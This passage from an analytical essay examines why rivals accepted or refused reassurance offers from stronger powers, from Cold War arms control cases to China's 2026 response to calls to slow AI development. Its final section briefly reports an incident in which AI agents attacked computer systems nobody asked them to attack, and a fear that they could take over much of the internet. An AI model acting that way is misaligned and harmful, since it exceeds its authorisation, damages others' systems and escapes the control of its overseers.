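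The survey shows that people use the source of a proposal as evidence, but not that they use it badly. To show bias, an experimenter would have to find that people rate a proposal lower because of its source even when they already know what it is worth to them.

In this case the distrust would have been at least partly mistaken. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages, beginning with a 50 percent cut in strategic arms over five to eight years. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, he saw the plan as a bold step that Reagan might accept, because Reagan had spoken so strongly of a world without nuclear weapons. He also "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts by adopting a plan that two senior Soviet officials, Akhromeyev and Kornienko, had drafted.

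American officials were suspicious of Gorbachev's proposal, which he had made public. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, one recalled thinking that Gorbachev was clearly making it "only for its effect". Soviet officials had drawn the same conclusion about Eisenhower. But Reagan chose not to dismiss the plan as propaganda, and his advisers wrote a detailed counter-proposal to find out whether the Soviets were serious. This was a sensible way to deal with distrust, because a detailed reply would be useful to a sincere government and awkward for an insincere one.

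### The Israeli and Palestinian studies

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of people living through a conflict. In one, Israeli Jews read a peace plan written by the Israeli government and rated it lower when they were told it came from the Palestinians. In another, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

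The second study also separated Jewish hawks from doves. Arabs and Jewish hawks thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. So hawks could distrust their own government's proposal much as they would a foreign one, which fits the idea that people judge a source by its aims as well as its nationality.

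The first study is stronger evidence of a practical problem than of irrationality. The Israelis who disliked the plan were rejecting terms their own negotiators had thought acceptable, but the researchers had falsely told them that the Palestinians wrote it. A careful reader might look for a trap in a plan that the other side had written.

The third study looked at how people interpret an offer's terms, where reasonable distrust and bias seem hardest to separate. If a plan promises "security arrangements" along a border, a reader who thinks the other side wrote it may picture the other side's soldiers at the checkpoints. That reading is sound if the other side would decide what the phrase meant. But if the plan already specifies whose soldiers will stand there, the reader is judging it by its supposed author instead of its text.

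People judge an offer by how the other side reportedly reacts to it, as well as by who made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to …*, Israeli Jews read about a concession proposed by their own side, along with a report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. They thought less of the offer when they read that the Palestinians had accepted it, which suggests that a leader can lose support at home for an offer because the rival accepts it.

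### How Dulles read Soviet concessions

The best-known study of an official who would not believe in an adversary's good faith is *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962), which took the American John Foster Dulles as a case study in how a statesman's beliefs shape his picture of another country. The study gave rise to what political psychologists call the inherent bad faith model. According to WordDisk's *Inherent bad faith model*, someone who reasons this way presumes that the other state is implacably hostile and dismisses any contrary evidence as a propaganda ploy or a sign of weakness.

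In May 1956, after Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. The remark had some logic, since the Soviet Union was short of labour and nobody could check what the men did next. But if Dulles would see a threat in either a larger or a smaller Soviet army, he could not use its size to judge whether Moscow was sincere.

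In terms of the earlier calculation, Dulles assumed that a hostile Soviet Union would make concessions as often as a friendly one. On that assumption, a concession is not evidence of either hostility or friendliness, so his conclusion followed from his premise. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) defended this kind of suspicion up to a point. It argued that someone who already believes the Russians are aggressive is being logical when he suspects their moves, and that no one can interpret ambiguous evidence without some theory. Jervis noted that Winston Churchill was right about Hitler but no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, since both men fitted each Nazi action into their existing beliefs.

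Jervis nevertheless thought that officials err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too easily. Part of his evidence came from an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards with the colours reversed. The participants needed longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and some at first mistook it for a normal one. They had nothing to gain from the mistake, which suggests that expectation alone can cause it.

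He suggested that officials decide beforehand what evidence would count against their theory, both as a safeguard and as a test of their reasoning. If an official says in advance that a Soviet troop cut would mean little because soldiers can become factory workers, others can examine the argument. But an official is protecting his belief if he would have welcomed the cut the week before and finds the objection only after the Soviets make it.

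Another of Jervis's hypotheses describes a clearer error. He proposed that people hold on to a belief more easily when contradictory evidence arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once, because they can explain away each piece. The timing should make no difference. Three independent concessions, each twice as likely from a sincere leader as from an insincere one, should raise an official's estimate that the leader is sincere from 20 percent to 67 percent, whether they come in one day or over three years. An official who dismisses each one as too small to matter will still be at 20 percent.

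Dulles did eventually change his mind to some extent. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower altered their view of the Soviet Union only in 1956, despite the changes that had followed Stalin's death three years earlier. Khrushchev denounced Stalin that year, which would fit Jervis's point about evidence arriving all at once. The delay is fair evidence that the two men reacted too slowly. But the change shows that even Dulles was not completely closed to evidence, so he does not quite fit the bad faith model based on his example.

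Holsti studied an American, but officials elsewhere probably had the same habit. *Perpetuating the Cold War* argues that virulent images of the enemy were particularly likely to emerge after the Second World War.

### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

Distrust may be well founded when the other side is much stronger. Suppose a government could gain 10 by breaking a promise. If its rival could inflict a loss of 12 in return, the government will keep its word out of self-interest. If the rival could inflict a loss of only 3, the government needs some other reason worth at least 7 to keep its word, such as its reputation with other countries. Both sides know from the start that the stronger one has less reason to keep its promises.

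Political scientists have studied the problem mainly in connection with threats. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) asked why compellent threats, which demand that the target do something such as give up territory, so often fail against much weaker countries. He argued that a target that gives in loses what was demanded and also gains a reputation for yielding.

Expecting further demands could lead a weak country to fight. Suppose it loses 10 by giving in to a demand and 30 by resisting. If there will never be another demand, it should give in. But if each concession brings another demand of the same size with probability *r*, its expected loss from always giving in is 10/(1 − *r*), which exceeds 30 when *r* is above two-thirds. The country then prefers to resist, even if it is certain that the stronger side will carry out its threat and that resisting will achieve nothing except an end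 to the demands.

In Sechser's model, a stronger side that understood how much the weaker side would lose by conceding could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return. He argues that strength makes this less likely because it contributes to information problems between the two sides. A powerful government may not realise how much it is asking for beyond the item named in its demand.

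Sechser also built a dataset of compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, described in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. In later statistical work on such threats, he found that targets resisted more often when the challenger was close by, had attacked them before or could project its power over long distances. All three make further demands more likely. The pattern supports his argument, though he acknowledged that the data could not directly show that fear of future demands was the cause.

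One objection is that governments choose when to make threats and how much to demand. Sechser himself points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that a coercer must weigh larger gains against a greater risk of war. If strong states take more risks and demand more, they will fail more often even when everybody believes their promises. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) criticises research on nuclear threats for not accounting enough for such strategic choices. Countries that yield easily may also do so before anyone makes a formal threat, which leaves the stubborn cases in the data.

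A target's fear of what a strong country will demand next can be reasonable in general but wrong in a particular case. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Jervis observes that the Finns who thought yielding would have grave consequences also tended to believe the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, although the two beliefs have no logical connection. He thought the Finns who wanted to make concessions were probably right that yielding would not have grave consequences and that the Soviets would not back down.

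### The experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain resistance more simply than Sechser does. They argue that a weak country sees nothing to gain by complying because it expects the stronger side to exploit or punish it anyway, not that it is trying to look tough. An assurance, which is a promise not to exploit or punish the other side if it complies, therefore matters as much as the threat. They quote Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who complained that even if Iraq did everything the inspectors asked, it would have no guarantee that the United States would not attack.

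An experiment in March 2018 tested the idea on 1,028 Americans. They all read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader threatened pressure on American forces if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

The researchers randomly varied two facts. China had military superiority in the region in half the scenarios, and the United States had it in the other half. The scenarios also described an earlier Chinese agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands. In some versions China had kept to the agreement for five years, and in others it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then estimated how likely China was to cause trouble if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even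 if the United States gave in.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, China's strength made its threat more believable and its promise less believable. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. Respondents who read that China had kept its word to Vietnam were about 13 percent less willing to resist.

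China's strength had little effect on whether people believed its promise. Differences in its power accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how much people believed the promise, and differences in its past conduct for about 2 percent. Overall, people were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its threat gained more credibility than its promise lost. Cebul and colleagues think greater strength could instead increase resistance if the threat were already fully believable, since extra power would then add little to the threat's credibility. That is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

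Ordinary Americans reading a story are also a poor substitute for a government whose survival is at stake. The researchers expect leaders to think further ahead than the public and so to worry more about assurances. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but those respondents also knew they would lose nothing if they were wrong.

The findings probably apply more strongly to offers than to threats. When a leading power threatens a rival, its strength gives the rival a reason to comply that may outweigh doubts about the promise. When it makes a good-faith offer without a threat, the rival has only the promise to consider, and in the experiment strength made the promise less credible.

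A strong country can make up for this with a record of restraint. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866 and then bound Germany by treaties. They think this delayed an alliance between France and Russia. Such a record is easy to damage. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after receiving assurances that the United States would not press for his removal, but in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

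### When strength makes an offer more plausible

An offer to disarm is arguably easier to believe when it comes from a strong country. If the other side cheats, a strong country loses only a little of its lead, so it can risk being generous. A weak country would be risking its survival, so others may well suspect a trick.

This reply is partly right but incomplete. In the two-round game, a stronger leader can make larger offers, but its small ones are less convincing. Suppose the leader would lose only 2 if it were exploited, instead of 10. A sincere leader could then put everything at stake in the first round. But an insincere leader would also lose less by pretending, so the smallest step that would expose it rises from 50 percent of the stakes to 70 percent.

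The rival also has to judge whether a leader that means its offer today will keep to it later, when the rival may be weaker or more exposed. Suppose a very strong leader has an 80 percent chance of meaning its offer, because it risks little, but only a 50 percent chance of then keeping to it, because nobody can punish it. For a more evenly matched leader, the chances might be 60 and 90 percent. If the deal depends on promises about the future, the chance that the leader both means the offer and keeps to it is 40 percent for the strong leader and 54 percent for the evenly matched one. If both sides hand over everything at once, only sincerity today matters, and the strong leader is the better partner, at 80 percent to 60.

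A leading power's strength should reassure a rival more than it alarms it when the two sides exchange at once, or in small instalments that either side can stop after a bad one. Strength should be more alarming when the rival must act first, when it cannot take back what it gives, or when the leader's advantage will grow in the meantime. The Atoms for Peace pool of nuclear material was closer to the first case, since countries would have filled it a little at a time and a Soviet government that felt cheated could have stopped contributing. Open Skies was an example of the second, because the Soviet Union could have closed its airspace again but could not have taken back what the Americans had learned about the location of its airfields.

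## Offers from a stronger power that were taken up

The Soviet Union accepted several later American offers, one of them within eight days. Their terms differed from those of the 1953 and 1955 offers, but the world had also changed by the time they were made.

### Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests

A halt to nuclear testing had already failed once. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. The halt began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years. According to McDonnell, the talks were complicated by doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion. The National Security Archive (2003) adds that Eisenhower and Kennedy both faced pressure to end the halt so that the United States could test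 small tactical weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

President John F. Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963), he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and spoke of the at least 20 million people it had lost in the Second World War. He announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In the meantime, he said, the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

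The pledge limited the United States little militarily, since it could keep testing underground and could resume atmospheric tests if another country did. Kennedy did face political attacks at home. *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (The Press, 1963) quotes Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on the test ban, who called the announcements a "soft policy" and said that going "hat in hand to Moscow" would be fruitless.

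The Soviet Union responded warmly to Kennedy's speech. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) recounts that Soviet officials stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and that *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. The Soviet Union also paused its own nuclear tests without announcing it. Within about ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which Kennedy had said in the speech was already under discussion.

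The Moscow talks began on 15 July. Khrushchev almost immediately told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would allow no inspections, and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. The State Department Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* shows that Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. They said they would accept a ban, without inspection, on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Khrushchev did not press for the non-aggression pact he wanted. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, their governments signed it on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October.

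The change in terms probably mattered more than the speech. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can detect it, whereas a small underground test can be mistaken for an earthquake. The negotiators left out underground tests, so each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory. The Soviet Union did not have to give up any secrecy, so the treaty did not carry the danger of exposure that Open Skies had.

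Khrushchev also had his own reason to sign. On 18 July Harriman told Washington he was starting to form a theory that Khrushchev was mainly concerned with his quarrel with China, and wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. This was a guess, but Harriman had access to Khrushchev that most outsiders lacked. If he was right, the treaty appealed to Moscow partly because of its effect on onlookers. An agreement's propaganda value can therefore help a rival to accept it, if the rival shares in that value.

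On 26 July Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note*. Khrushchev had just got a treaty he wanted and had every reason to be gracious. His decision to print the speech in June is better evidence that he valued it, because he did not yet know how the talks would end.

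The treaty did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Kennedy's speech resembled a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood had been promoting. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports a talk he gave to Tocsin, a Harvard student peace group, a month after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Osgood said that each hostile move in the cold war produced a hostile reply and confirmed each side's picture of the other as a monster, which made disarmament talks seem futile. But he saw hope in how quickly the two sides copied each other, since they might copy friendly moves too.

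He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As Bunn explains it, it works like this:

1. One side announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement. The step should be large enough for the other side to notice but too small to endanger the side taking it.
2. It invites the other side to take a step of its own choosing. Osgood thought that a specific demand would look excessive when tension was high.
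3. If the other side responds, the next step can be somewhat larger.
4. If it does not respond, the first side continues anyway with more small steps, until the change of policy is hard to deny.
5. If the other side does something hostile, the first side answers firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that it ends the process.

*Unilateral Initiatives: A Strategy in Search of a Theory* adds that a government should announce its steps in advance, publicise them widely, and avoid raising military spending on the assumption that the enemy is about to attack.

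Osgood required each step to be safe, but Kydd's model of reassurance implies that safe steps reveal little. Osgood's answer was to repeat them. Suppose a rival puts the chance that the leader is sincere at 20 percent, and a sincere leader is 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to take each small step. One step should raise the estimate to only 23 percent, but twelve should raise it to 69 percent.

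That calculation assumes that an insincere leader decides at each step whether to continue. If the leader has planned all twelve steps as a publicity campaign, the series is hardly more convincing than its first step. Osgood's strategy is therefore more persuasive if the steps get larger, because at some point an insincere leader would have to give up too much to continue.

The events of 1963 arguably support Osgood. Kennedy knew Osgood's work, according to an earlier article by Bunn, the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Kennedy's pledge on testing was public, small and reversible, and he stated a new policy alongside it. In the following months the two sides also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of fissile material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Nobody verified these steps or negotiated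 them in detail. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

But Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so the speech cannot have persuaded him to hold them. Kennedy's advisers had also consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, and similar consultations preceded each of the later cuts, so these moves look more like unwritten bargains than independent gestures. Kennedy was asking for something specific, a treaty, although Osgood advised against making specific requests. Because the Soviet Union replied so quickly, the events of 1963 did not test Osgood's most distinctive advice, to keep going when the other side does nothing.

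Both governments also had other reasons to cooperate. The Cuban crisis had frightened them, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. By autumn the exchange of gestures was slowing. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election year. The Belfer Center article says he overlooked further steps under President Johnson.

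The events of 1963 are reasonable evidence that unilateral steps can speed up an agreement both sides already want, but they give little reason to think such steps can persuade a government that does not want one.

### Bush's nuclear initiatives

By 1991 the Soviet Union was no longer far behind in nuclear weapons, but its economy was failing and its government was losing control of the country. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea) and destroy most of them. It would keep a small number in Europe, remove those on its surface ships, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush did not make any of this depend on a treaty.

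Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships. He also took bombers off alert and stopped nuclear tests for a year. Bunn calls the reductions that followed the fastest in the history of nuclear weapons.

Giving up the American weapons was less of a sacrifice than their number suggests. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes a study by the military's Joint Staff that recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and unreliable, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to eliminate nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. But the Pentagon's policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly objected to giving up the artillery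 shells. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, civilian officials also insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

A rival explanation is that the Soviet Union accepted mainly because it was weak, and that Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a chance to do something he needed to do anyway. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. According to NTI, the attempt convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across a country that was breaking up, and Moscow had at least as much reason as Washington to want them in fewer, safer places. Sokov and Potter say the reasons for the positive Soviet response corresponded closely to the American ones.

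This explanation is strong but incomplete, because weakness does not always make a government more willing to give things up. In 1955, weakness gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse inspection by an enemy. In 1991 the danger came from inside the country, and Bush's proposal reduced it without letting American inspectors in. Bush's announcement also seems to have shaped the reply, since Gorbachev responded eight days later with cuts to the same kinds of weapons. A treaty would have taken much longer to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later.

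Bush's initiative probably affected how quickly the Soviet Union acted and what it promised, but fear of losing control explains much of why it was willing to act at all. The two causes appeared within weeks of each other, so there is no way to measure how much each contributed.

Moving this quickly meant that neither side had a right to check what the other had destroyed, so Americans had to rely on their own intelligence and on what Russian officials told them.

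Bush's initiative also casts some doubt on the idea that a leading power must prepare an offer with its rival in private. Small groups drafted the plans in both capitals, and Bush's group left out even the State Department until the last moment. Eisenhower's advisers had been just as secretive about Open Skies, but his plan could not start until the Soviet Union agreed, whereas Bush could begin withdrawing weapons whatever Gorbachev said.

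### The Open Skies Treaty

Bush revived Open Skies on 12 May 1989, partly for the reasons Soviet officials had suspected in 1955. According to Boulden, people saw Gorbachev as the source of bold proposals and the United States as merely reacting, and Bush needed to regain the initiative. *Pravda* dismissed his ideas as "offers from the past". This time the suspicion faded quickly, and in September the Soviet government accepted the idea in principle.

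The plan now covered all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Canada took the lead in promoting it, with support from Hungary, and in January 1990 it carried out a trial flight over Hungarian territory. But when talks opened in Ottawa the next month, the Soviet Union asked for much tighter limits than NATO did:

| | NATO position, 1990 | Soviet position, 1990 | Treaty, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
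| Flights each year | About 150 over each alliance | About 30 | A quota for each country, with 42 over the United States |
| Aircraft | The inspecting country's own | The inspected country's own | The inspected country may insist on using its own |
| Sensors | Able to see at night and through cloud | Strict limits | Night and all-weather sensors, with image detail limited to 30 centimetres |
| Images | Each alliance decides how to share them | Everyone has access | Any member can buy a copy at cost |

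The Soviet Union got the terms it wanted on the images and much of what it wanted on the aircraft. Sensors also had to be commercially available to every member, which prevented the richer countries from using secret technology. In return, members had to open their whole territory and could restrict flights only for safety. Eisenhower's plan had allowed unlimited flights, with each side keeping its own photographs.

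Satellites had also made inspection less dangerous for the Soviet Union, because a government has little left to protect by refusing inspection once most of its secrets are known. In the earlier airfield example, if satellites had already shown the leader 18 of the rival's 20 airfields, full inspection would reduce the number of surviving airfields by an average of 1.8 instead of 10.8.

The flights offered more to the smaller members. Joe Clark, the Canadian foreign minister, argued that only large countries had satellites and that the others needed to judge for themselves whether their neighbours were keeping arms agreements. Poland or Belgium could now have its own photographs. Aircraft could also reach a site at short notice, while satellites followed predictable paths.

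The plan was also linked to disarmament, as the Soviet Union had demanded since 1955. Boulden quotes the former American official McGeorge Bundy, who wrote that no one in Washington in the 1950s seems to have looked for "a balancing incentive" to offer Moscow in return for aerial inspection. By 1990 the two alliances were negotiating cuts in their conventional forces, and the flights could help verify the cuts.

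Satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for almost thirty years before Bush made his proposal, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Gorbachev's policy of openness was not enough either. The talks in Budapest in the spring of 1990 ended without agreement, and Soviet negotiators were still complaining, as Bulganin had in 1955, that the plan left out American bases in other countries. Boulden, writing that year, thought both superpowers had lost interest. The countries involved signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Better terms made the treaty safer to accept, but completing it seems to have required a change of government in Moscow.

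The Open Skies treaty came into force on 1 January 2002, almost ten years after it was signed, once Russia and Belarus had ratified it. Members made 67 flights in the first year. The United States and Russia later accused each other of violations. Washington complained that Russia restricted flights near Russian-controlled parts of Georgia and had refused access to a military exercise in 2019. The United States left on 22 November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The treaty still has 32 members, but it no longer covers the two countries Eisenhower had in mind.

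The withdrawals suggest that terms which make an agreement acceptable do not necessarily make it last. The United States had its own satellites and would lose little by giving up the flights. Ukraine, which had fewer other ways to watch Russian forces, had opposed the American withdrawal. The Soviet Union had wanted image sharing in 1990, but it then became a reason for Russia to leave, because the remaining members could not guarantee that they would keep their photographs of Russia from the Americans. Still, the treaty was hardly a failure, since it had been in force for almost nineteen years when the United States left.

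### The renunciation of biological weapons

A leading power can also make a real sacrifice, see its rival sign a treaty and still be deceived. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons. The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile, keeping only research on defences.

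In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and possessing such weapons but has no inspection system. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that after the cold war the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a large and advanced offensive programme all along.

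Destroying a whole class of working weapons is much stronger evidence of good faith than a speech, but it does not make the rival sincere. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union could comply and save the cost of the weapons, or cheat and become the only superpower that had them. Without inspection, cheating carried little risk. Soviet officials may also have assumed that the Americans were cheating, since they could not inspect American laboratories either.

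The test ban had no inspectors, but other countries could detect a violation from a distance, which they could not do with a laboratory growing anthrax. Coe and Vaynman's model requires that an agreement be safe to join and that the parties be able to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention exposed so little that it was safe to join, but it did not meet the second requirement.

Despite the deception, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. One official reason for giving up biological weapons was that they were unpredictable, so the decision may have been sensible even if the Soviet Union cheated, which made it a safe but less informative first step.

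### Comparing the cases

The table compares these four cases with the original Open Skies offer. "Private preparation" means that the leading power sounded out its rival before announcing the offer.

| Case | Leader bore a cost first | Limited exposure | Benefit to the rival | Private preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | No | No | Small | No | Refused |
| Test suspension, 1963 | A small one | Yes, no inspection | Less fallout and an advantage over China | Yes | Treaty signed in eight weeks |
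| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | A moderate one | Yes, no inspection | Safer control of its own warheads | Little | Matched in eight days |
| Open Skies, 1989 to 1992 | No | Yes, through quotas and sensor limits | Shared images and a check on arms cuts | Little, but long talks afterwards | Treaty signed in under three years, though both powers later left |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes, no inspection | Savings, or a secret advantage | None evident | Treaty signed and secretly violated |

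Limited exposure fits the results best, since it was a feature of every case where the Soviet Union or Russia signed or reciprocated, but not of the one it refused. Yet it was not enough in 1953, when Moscow turned down the Atoms for Peace pool, which also did not require a general system of inspection.

Five cases can prove very little. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and these cases cover only a few. All five involve the same two rivals, and it is easy to find a benefit to the rival once one knows it accepted. The accepted offers also coincided with large political changes, such as the split with China and the Soviet collapse, which might have produced agreements on other terms. A few cases can still show that a condition is not always necessary. The Open Skies Treaty shows that a rival will sometimes sign even though the leader has made no real sacrifice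 first, and the initiatives of 1991 show that a rival may respond without long private preparation.

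## How China received American calls to slow AI in 2026

The most prominent American call to slow AI in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Unlike the presidents who had made the offers to Moscow, he could not promise anything on behalf of the United States, and President Donald Trump dismissed the idea within two days. Some Chinese officials and commentators still answered much as Soviet writers had answered Eisenhower.

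### The American lead in late 2026

The United States was ahead in AI, but by much less than it had been in nuclear weapons. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Models from the two countries had taken turns at the top of various rankings since early 2025. Qi, a writer for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, also quotes JPMorgan analysts who judged that several Chinese models released that summer came close to the best American ones and cost much less to run, though the United States still led in capability.

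A gap in test scores is hard to compare with a ratio of warheads. A few points can separate a model that finishes a long task from one that fails halfway, and outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. The United States also had better access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and its export controls kept the best of them from China. The American lead was therefore probably larger in the capacity to build future models than in the models already on sale.

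### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting development. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

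He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
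3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei paired these steps with measures against China. He asked Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and its use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. He wrote that if the United States carried out these measures well, they would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He acknowledged that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

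Anthropic had supported both a joint pause and holding China back for some time before its head called for everyone to slow down. In June, CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that the company thought a real pause would require firms in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls. Anthropic also argued in a paper on where the competition might stand in 2028 that democracies should secure a "commanding lead".

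Trump wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI without slowing development. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed a moratorium, saying it would cost the country its edge over China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither could sign an agreement with Beijing. Even if China had accepted the proposal, the American government was not willing to join it.

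### How a slowdown would change the gap

Chip controls and a joint slowdown interfere with each other. Suppose, for example, that the leader's best model scores 6 points higher than the rival's on some scale, and that the leader gains 10 points a year while the rival gains 12. A slowdown halves a side's speed, and chip controls cut the rival's speed by a third, whether or not it has slowed down.

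| | Leader's gain per year | Rival's gain per year | Leader's advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side slows | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both slow | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the leader slows | 5 | 12 | −8 |
| Only the leader slows, with chip controls | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Both slow, with chip controls | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Even without chip controls, an equal slowdown helps the leader, which is a mild form of the freeze effect. The rival would catch up in three years if neither side slowed down and in six if both did.

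A leader that slows alone soon falls behind, so an American who wants a slowdown might also want chip controls. In this example, the controls leave the two sides level if only the leader slows. If the rival also slows while the controls stay in place, the leader's advantage grows from 6 points to 8. The controls that protect the leader if the rival refuses to slow down therefore also give the rival a reason to refuse.

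In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

The example accounts only for who is ahead. If unchecked AI might escape everyone's control, China could be safer under a slowdown even while falling further behind. Whether China could accept the proposal would then depend on whether its leaders feared AI more than they feared a larger American lead.

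### The official reply and a mistaken report

At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper its governance (official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). Guo did not mention Amodei or chip controls, or say whether China would consider slowing down.

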